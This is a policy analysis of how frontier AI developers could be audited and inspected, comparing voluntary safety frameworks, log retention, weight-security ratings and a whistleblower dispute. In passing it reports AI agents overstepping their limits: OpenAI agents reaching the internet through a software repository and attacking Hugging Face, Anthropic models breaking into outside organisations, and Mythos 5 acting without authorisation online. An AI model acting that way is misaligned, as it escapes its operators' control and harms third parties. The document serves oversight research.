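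Resident inspection of nuclear plants and supervision of banks have both failed badly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant had resident inspectors, and there had been signs of the leak for years. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve later concluded in a review that its supervisors had seen problems but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. An AI law could make this failure to enforce repairs less likely by setting a deadline for each repair and letting examiners stop a training run if the developer misses it.

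### Internal auditors and levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett (2025) proposes that developers set up an internal team to check whether the company's risk controls work and report to the board of directors instead of the executives. The team could find weak practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that such a team slows work down, that senior managers may capture it, and that it helps only if its members can recognise bad practices.

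An internal team can look at sensitive systems every day without giving any outsider access. At OpenAI, such a team might have passed word of the agents' message board from the team that saw it in May to the leaders who still hadn't heard of it in July. But an internal team's reports stay inside the company, so they can't reassure anyone who distrusts its board of directors.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits based on deep access to non-public information. Auditors would verify what a developer says about its safety and security, and judge its practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 is an audit of limited duration and access, close to the best current practice. Level 4 is continuous verification that should stay reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends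 Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

To see why there are several levels, suppose a developer says that no more than 20 people can copy its weights. The table is an illustration and does not reproduce the paper's levels.

| What the auditor may use | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The model's public interface | Nothing about the claim |
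| Written policies and staff interviews | The company has such a rule, and the staff know it |
| A list of permissions that the company supplies | The company listed 20 people or fewer on that date |
| Direct access to the permission system and a year of its logs | The company kept to the limit on the systems examined |
| Continuous access, independent traffic meters and freedom to search for undeclared copies | The company probably has no large hidden route to the weights |

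An auditor who has seen only the list can't honestly write that the company obeys its rule. METR was in a similar position at the start of its July review, when it had only the transcripts OpenAI had selected.

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model can prove that it has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt or some fine-tuning might bring it out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need to examine a model's inner workings and development records. An audit of dangerous capabilities may therefore need controlled access to the weights, though an audit of their protection against theft usually doesn't.

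### Audits by calendar and audits by trigger

Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028. If an intruder copies a developer's weights unnoticed on a random day, and the developer deletes its logs after 30 days, the annual auditor has only about an 8% chance (30 days out of 365) of finding the entries for that day. If the developer keeps its logs for six months, the chance rises to half. To cover the whole year, the developer would have to keep its logs for at least a year plus the time the audit takes.

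Calendar audits reach companies that have noticed nothing wrong, and they are good at finding slow decay, such as a permission list that has grown from 20 names to 60. But a company that knows the date can tidy up the week before. Unannounced visits make this harder, though on their own, four a year on random days have only about a 29% chance of catching a lapse that lasts 30 days.

An audit trigger can bring inspectors in soon after an event, while the evidence is fresh. It works only if somebody notices the event and the law defines it clearly enough that the company can't argue that it doesn't count.

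| Trigger | False alarms | How a company could evade it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incident | Few, because the company makes the report | Decide that the event doesn't meet the definition, or investigate slowly | The reporting deadline, plus the time before discovery |
| Suspected theft of weights | Many, if every odd transfer counts | Avoid recording a suspicion | Hours if monitors work, months if they don't |
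| Capability threshold | Some, because test results vary | Test late or half-heartedly | None, if testing takes place during training |
| Credible whistleblower report | Some, from mistakes or grudges | Restrict who knows, or frighten staff | However long the employee hesitates |
| Gap in the logs | Very many, because machines crash | Move the activity to unlogged systems | Minutes, if an authority receives regular hashes |

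A reported incident is the easiest trigger to write into law, but the weakest on its own. Under California's definition of an incident, the Hugging Face attack would apparently not have triggered an inspection. Suspected theft works better as a trigger if the law lists observable signs, such as outgoing traffic above the cap, a copy of the weights on an unregistered device, or an outsider offering the model for sale. The company then can't avoid an inspection by declining to call the event suspicious.

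Reaching a capability threshold could trigger an inspection without any accusation against the developer. Inspectors would check whether the defences still suit a model that has become more dangerous, and could do so before anything goes wrong. An inspection would have been natural in August 2026, when OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might have reached "Critical" hacking ability. To keep developers from postponing capability tests, the law could also require an inspection after a set increase in training compute.

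Inspectors need a way to filter out log gaps that have ordinary explanations. Suppose 40 servers hold weights and each loses part of its log once a year because of a crash or an update. If maintenance records explain 95% of these 40 gaps within a day, inspectors have two left to look into each year, which is manageable. They would have thousands if they had to look into every gap on every server in a large company.

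Whistleblower reports also need to be screened, but the company shouldn't do the screening. An official could ask for a sworn statement or a supporting document and decide within three days whether the report is credible. An employee may be wrong about what happened and still have good reason to report it, so protection from dismissal shouldn't depend on what the inspectors find.

The best arrangement is probably an annual audit, a few surprise visits and all five triggers, with the scope of access matched to the event. An unexplained two-hour gap in one server's logs might justify reading only that server's records from around the gap, while a confirmed theft of the weights would justify reading all records connected with them.

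### From trigger to inspection

The procedure after a trigger should separate copying records from reading them. Copying costs the company little, and a delay may cost the investigators everything. One possible version would run as follows:

1. **Hour 0.** The developer reports the event, or an official sends a notice naming the trigger and the systems involved.
2. **Hour 1.** The developer stops deleting records from those systems. An objection does not suspend this duty.
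3. **Hour 24.** The developer makes an encrypted copy of the records, without the weights themselves, and lodges its hash with the authority.
4. **Day 3.** The developer may ask a judge to cancel or narrow the inspection.
5. **Day 7.** The judge rules. If the inspection goes ahead, inspectors open the permitted parts of the copy on the company's premises.
6. **Day 90.** The developer may delete the copy unless the authority has justified keeping it longer.

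In an emergency, such as a theft still in progress, a judge could approve the inspection within hours and hear the company's side afterwards. Even the ordinary timetable is far shorter than the 75 days an evaluation might take under the EU's rules.

American constitutional law gives some support to this order of events. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because it gave hotel owners no chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The court added that an officer who reasonably suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing. A sealed copy likewise preserves digital records while a demand for access is contested.

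The seal needs a key that no party can use or withhold alone. Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, can divide the key among the developer, the authority and the court so that any two can rebuild it. The key is a number, represented by the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. This prevents the authority from reading the records in secret and the developer from blocking a court's ruling by losing its share.

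### Objections and remedies

#### A new route for thieves

Outside auditors would give spies more people to bribe or hack. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release, through access Anthropic had provided to a contractor. Using a model is less serious than having its weights. Hackers can also steal records held by governments. In 2015 the US personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of about 21.5 million people.

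Most inspectors don't need access to the weights. To find out who copied the weights, they need permission lists, access logs and traffic measurements, which they can read in a room at the company on machines with no outside connection. The developer can log what the inspectors open, and the government can vet them as strictly as the company's own staff. The few who test a model directly can use the same restricted interface as researchers. Some risk remains even with these limits, so an inspection is justified only if what it might reveal is worth that risk.

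#### Trade secrets and legal privilege

Inspectors would see unreleased products and training methods. US law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose without authorisation trade secrets they learn at work, and an AI law could extend that rule to private auditors. It is harder to stop auditors who later join a competitor from using what they remember. A waiting period before such moves would help, as it does in banking.

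Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. Companies often have lawyers hire the technical firm that investigates a breach, so they can argue that its report is also privileged. At OpenAI, CrowdStrike worked for the lawyers. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege protects the communication, not the underlying facts. A pre-existing server log does not become privileged because a lawyer later receives a copy.

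Congress has solved part of this problem for banks. A bank can give privileged documents to its federal supervisor without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else, including people who sue it. An AI law with the same provision would remove a sound reason for developers to refuse examiners an honest internal account of what went wrong.

#### Too few auditors, and who pays them

Examining a frontier developer takes rare skills and a great deal of reading. Tidy (2026) reports in *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* that Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the independent report on the July incident, went through tens of thousands of the agents' messages and reasoning records. Placing ten resident examiners at each of six developers would take 60 people. At an assumed $500,000 each, they would cost $30 million a year, which the companies could easily afford. Finding 60 qualified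 people who don't already work for those companies would be harder. Congress lets the federal bank regulators set their own pay scales, and it could let the agency employing these examiners do the same.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment and support independent assessments. Such institutions might ease the shortage, but supporting an assessment is a much weaker commitment than admitting an examiner who arrives unannounced.

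An auditor whom the company chooses and pays, as in Illinois, has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, some plants instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others might recheck their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

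A state could apply all three changes to AI audits. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult with only a handful of qualified firms, so rechecking may matter more at first. A second team could repeat a small part of each audit and publish how often its findings differed from the first team's.

Funding public examiners through a levy means developers don't hire them directly, but it doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and banks can sometimes change supervisors. The mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC for a rival agency in 2007, the year before it nearly collapsed and Bank of America bought it. AI developers should not be able to change supervisors.

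### The dispute over contact with METR

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

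The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although dealing with METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to be able to punish staff who mishandle secrets, even if they sent them to a respected evaluator, but it can also use a rule on secrets as a convenient reason to remove critics. An outsider can't decide between the two accounts without seeing what the researchers sent and what OpenAI had authorised.

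METR had no legal right to information from OpenAI, so OpenAI set the terms on which its staff could talk to METR and decided itself whether staff had broken those terms. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 don't cover reports to a private evaluator. Staff who watched three colleagues lose their jobs may now tell METR less, and METR would have no way of knowing what they had left out.

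Nuclear rules, by contrast, bar operators from punishing workers for giving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission information about possible safety violations, and a worker fired for doing so can complain to the Labor Department. If AI auditors had a comparable status, an employee could answer their questions without first asking a manager how much to say. OpenAI could still dismiss someone for sending an auditor material unrelated to the audit, but an official outside the company would then hear both accounts and see the messages.

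## Voluntary commitments and how far companies have kept them

METR could review OpenAI's July incident only because OpenAI agreed. Much of what developers do to protect weights and keep logs also began as voluntary promises. The earliest were in two short lists agreed with governments, and the companies then wrote longer documents of their own.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments on AI to the Biden White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. In the commitment on model weights, they promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. This commitment applied to models more powerful than any on the market in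 mid-2023 and was to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

The commitment doesn't say which attackers the defences should stop. It doesn't mention logs either, though a company can hardly detect a disloyal employee without them. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitment and named no organisation to check compliance.

In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each agreed to decide which risks would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below that limit, including through "robust security controls" for unreleased weights. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't stay below the limit. On outside review, the companies agreed only to explain "how, if at all" they involve governments, academics and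 the public, so the commitments don't require them to involve anyone.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twenty companies had joined the commitments by December 2025, four more than at the start, but only twelve had published a framework, ten months after the deadline. Of those twelve, eleven covered the security of model weights (the exception was Naver, a South Korean company), and eight set conditions for halting development. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

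### What the frameworks promise

The table compares five frameworks. Those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the 2025 versions.

| Company | Protection of weights | Logging | Outside review | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approval by several people; temporary access; limits on outgoing data | Central security logs; no period | Outside reviewers for some of its risk reports | Sophisticated or state-compromised insiders; states using new attack chains |
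| OpenAI | Encryption; approval by several people; restricted egress by default | "Detailed logging" of access; no period | Security audits; outside experts "may" advise on risk | None named |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | No period | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks | Depends on the level |
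| Meta | Access for a core team, or for a few experts at the highest risk level | No period | Outside experts help to identify threats | None named |
| xAI | Enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" | No period | May show unredacted documents to governments or qualified testers | States, by implication |

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI promises to screen employees and contractors, watch for unusual activity and limit how fast people can query unreleased weights. It also promises to reassess the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI says it runs its models in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default".

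OpenAI's agents used a software repository to reach the internet on 26 May, the same month OpenAI adopted the framework. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because a default restriction can exist and still fail. An outsider would also find it hard to prove a breach of several other promises. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access to model parameters, so it could do neither without breaking that commitment.

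OpenAI cites security audits by outside firms, but these assess something different from what RAND assesses. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company describes worked over a period, often six to twelve months. ISO 27001 certification confirms that a company manages information security systematically. Neither establishes that the company could stop a criminal syndicate or a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights.

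Google DeepMind's promise is easier to test because it uses RAND's scale of security levels. If its models reach the threshold for automating AI research, an assessor can check whether its defences meet security level 4 (SL4). But Google presents the levels as recommendations, and says the whole industry should adopt the higher ones.

In its framework, Meta promises to protect models at the highest risk level against theft only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta decides what is practicable, so the promise may be weakest when good security would be most expensive.

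Microsoft's 2025 framework is unusually specific about future security measures. It says that models with critical capabilities would probably need tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging, and physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. These measures are close to RAND's for SL4, but Microsoft describes them as likely requirements, not as defences it already has.

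### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic has published more of its history than its competitors have, including old versions of its policy and marked-up changes, so outsiders can follow how its security promises evolved.

The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force until early 2026 required stronger protection, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The security part was meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights.

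In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published a non-binding description of the controls it planned. Staff would no longer have permanent, highly privileged access to weights. To get temporary access, they would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Decoys, including fake model weights, would help reveal intruders. Anthropic would collect its main security logs in one place and set automatic alerts for access to weights. It mentioned log retention but did not say how long it would keep the logs.

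#### Activation in May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed this level of protection. It explained that its policy allowed a stricter standard than it was sure a model required, and that acting early gave it time to refine the safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the standard's two sets of safeguards, against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

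The company said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing bandwidth. Nine days earlier, the Commerce Department had announced that it was withdrawing the only federal rule that would have required such limits, so for a while the company's voluntary policy was stricter than the law.

#### The change eight days earlier

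On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard it was about to meet. Until then, a footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. The table applies the two versions to four hypothetical employees.

| Employee who tries to steal weights | Before 14 May | After 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| An office worker with little technical skill, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
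| A sophisticated systems engineer who wants to sell them | Covered | Excluded |
| An office worker whom a foreign state is blackmailing | Covered | Excluded |
| A highly sophisticated engineer working for a foreign state | Excluded | Excluded |

Anthropic called this a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had access to the systems that process weights. With 20 such employees, the exclusion might matter little, but with several hundred, the standard left out many of the people best placed to steal a model.

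Anthropic had a reasonable case for the new wording. An engineer who maintains the systems that hold the weights is very hard to stop, and admitting this is more honest than claiming full protection. Although the new wording excluded such people, Anthropic still promised controls against most insider risk. But changing the requirement eight days before having to meet it raises the suspicion that Anthropic would have failed the old one. Anthropic published no assessment against the old wording that could have settled the question.

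Despite the similar names, ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic signed that summer, because the code's minimum security goal covers insiders.

#### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced most of the policy on 24 February 2026. When it wrote the first version in 2023, it expected that a single company could not manage some later safeguards, such as strong protection against states, and hoped that governments would help by the time those safeguards were needed. Anthropic concluded that this help had come only in part, but that the policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards.

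The new version relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets itself public goals with target dates, and regular Risk Reports, in which it estimates the danger from its models. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require a pause. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This gives Anthropic's managers less control over who checks their work, but the reviewers assess a report written by the company.

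Anthropic can change its safety goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives those it has completed or "meaningfully modified". One goal was to automate the search for requests that get past its biological and chemical weapons filters, and to do this at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic says it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This counts in favour of voluntary goals, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

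#### The August 2026 Risk Report

In the August report, Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of unknown software flaws, were still "out of scope" for its safeguards. According to Faisal, Anthropic considered its security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It added that no frontier developer, including itself, met the necessary standard, and that it was investing heavily to do so.

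That admission weakens the original case for the exclusion. In 2025 Anthropic justified leaving out the strongest states partly by arguing that an ASL-3 model wouldn't add much to what they could already do. By August 2026 its models had broken into real organisations during tests, and even a capable state might gain a good deal from a copy, but Anthropic had kept the exclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weight security among the barriers against a model that acts on its own.

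The same report disclosed a failure that nobody outside the company had noticed. For eleven months, Anthropic had not applied its bioweapons filters to conversations with contractors. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of these conversations at 133 million. That is about 400,000 a day. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentary, notes that Anthropic had also overlooked the gap and retroactively downgraded an earlier assessment after finding it.

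The filters protect against misuse, not theft, but a missing egress limit could go unnoticed in the same way. The company may believe it is keeping a promise when it isn't. Nobody could have found the gap by reading the published policy, but an outside auditor with access to the configuration might have found it within months.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful for the disclosures, some of them alarming, because Anthropic didn't have to make them. But he assumed that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst, which readers can't check.

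### How long companies keep conversations and logs

Companies are more precise about customers' conversations than about their own security records. These were the main periods in their consumer privacy terms in autumn 2025:

| Company | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons |
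| Anthropic (Claude) | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to five years if the user allows training | Up to two years; the filters' scores up to seven |
| Google (Gemini app) | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 or 36 | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| xAI (Grok) | Up to 30 days after deletion | Longer for safety, security or legal reasons |

Anthropic keeps scores for seven years, which is a useful compromise. A score shows that a filter flagged a conversation as possibly breaking the rules, and it takes up almost no space. After two years, an investigator could still see that an account had set off the filters many times, but not what its owner had asked.

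None of the five frameworks compared above includes a promise to keep security logs for a set time. OpenAI's "detailed logging" could mean keeping logs for 30 days or ten years. Its yearly audits probably require it to keep some records for months, but records kept for an audit may not include every log that an investigator needs.

The companies favor keeping conversations over access logs, although access logs are more useful for investigating a theft and easier to justify keeping. In April 2026, Anthropic said it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Writing the report was a goal in its roadmap, but that goal did not require Anthropic to keep any records for longer.

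### Compliance with the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on their public conduct. They broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and gave each company credit for every criterion its disclosures met. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

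Weight security was among the weakest areas. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so the overall average is low more because most companies said nothing about it than because all of them scored poorly.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, not how well they protected their weights. A company that published nothing would get zero however good its defences were, and a good description of poor defences might score well. Companies have a sound reason to keep some details from thieves, but they could disclose others without helping an attacker, such as whether an outside team had tested their defences and which class of attacker it had imitated. Two years after the promise, most signatories had given the public no evidence that they had kept it.

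### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates but not states. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3, which means they may not reliably stop criminals either.

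Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' defences, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match the risks they describe. She thought they could do much more and should be required to.

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This seriously limits them, because someone outside the company can't see whether two people really have to approve each request for the weights, or how low the egress limit is. But an assessor without access can miss weaknesses as well as defences, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain but doesn't show that it is too low. Reuters couldn't confirm the report independently, and the assessments aren't public.

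The rating agrees with what Anthropic wrote in August about attacks by states. The dispute is about criminals and insiders, and Anthropic could largely settle it by giving RAND or another assessor access to its systems and letting them publish a rating without the details.

The ratings don't show that either company broke its own framework. Anthropic had openly excluded attacks by the strongest states. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which attackers its defences must stop, so no rating could prove that OpenAI had fallen short of it. The EU code does specify a minimum class of attacker, so the companies' duties under it are a separate matter.

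### Government guidance without mandates

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that this testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on companies to do so voluntarily.

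That goodwill looked uncertain in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the Institute wouldn't get to test the two companies' latest models. It would have been Anthropic's second refusal in a month. In early August, the Institute had reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Nothing public shows that the Institute's report caused the refusals, but a tester that needs companies' permission has a reason to worry about what it publishes.

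*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the AI Security Institute on 12 October 2026, sets out the technical practices the Institute considers most urgent. The Institute says that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models. It wants to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, but says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

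Voluntary guidance makes sense for a body that has no regulatory powers and needs the companies' help. Such a body can move faster than a legislature and learn which practices work before anyone writes them into law. But the guidance has no effect on a company that declines to take part.

Five weeks later, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). These include the lack of legal powers to get access to models, of independent checks on safety claims and of compulsory incident reporting.

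The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA had published voluntary guidance of their own in October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence". One practice is to collect, keep and analyse evidence, and another is to notify the government. The guidance also recommends that companies look closely at any channel through which an agent could copy model weights.

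The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that compromises the limits set by its operator, even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify, although it apparently fell outside California's legal definition. The agencies also define near misses, which would probably include the behaviour behind the 27 June alert if it didn't already count as an incident. A theft of weights by human hackers isn't a control incident, because no agent acted on its own, but ordinary cybersecurity guidance covers it.

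The voluntary definition is therefore better than the binding one for learning from incidents, but a company can ignore it without penalty. Legislators could copy the definition into law and leave the detailed practices voluntary.

### Can promises do the work of law?

#### Speed and expertise

The best argument for voluntary measures is that companies can adopt them faster than legislatures can pass laws. Anthropic published its first policy almost two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply and more than two years before California's law took effect. OpenAI announced new monitoring rules within about a month of tracing the Hugging Face attack to its agents.

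Companies also know their own systems. An engineer who works with a model every day can tell whether an egress limit would prevent theft of the weights or only block research. If companies share the results of early experiments with such limits, regulators get evidence that they couldn't get from a theoretical study.

Voluntary commitments can also become the basis of law, as companies' early frameworks did for California's SB 53. Without those frameworks, legislators would have known less about what to require.

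#### Changing the promise

A company that can quickly improve its rules can also quickly weaken them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one a month. Many of the changes were harmless, and some, such as the trust's new powers, made the policy stronger. But Anthropic (2026) still describes the policy as "a voluntary framework", and even under SB 53 the company decides which changes to make without needing anyone's approval.

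Competition can also weaken voluntary commitments. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It promised to disclose any adjustment publicly and to check that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. The clause is understandable, since a company gains little by withholding a capability that anyone can get elsewhere, but it works less well for weight security. Even if a thief can steal a rival's poorly guarded model, the theft of a second model adds to the harm if that model is better at something dangerous.

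Outside review can lapse in the same way. After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced an in-depth analysis of the incidents, and the company planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but it could have chosen another reviewer, a narrower scope or no review.

#### The cost of being candid

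Voluntary disclosure also exposes the companies that disclose the most to more criticism. Journalists covering the December ratings soon cited Anthropic's admission that strong attackers were out of scope as evidence against the company. Critics had no similar admission to quote from a rival that had named no attackers. Lawyers at other companies have probably noticed this and may well advise them to disclose less.

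Requiring every developer to tell at least a regulator which attackers it can't yet stop would remove that disadvantage. The requirement wouldn't force any company to reach a particular security level. Anthropic has already shown that a developer can disclose this without giving thieves a useful description of its defences.
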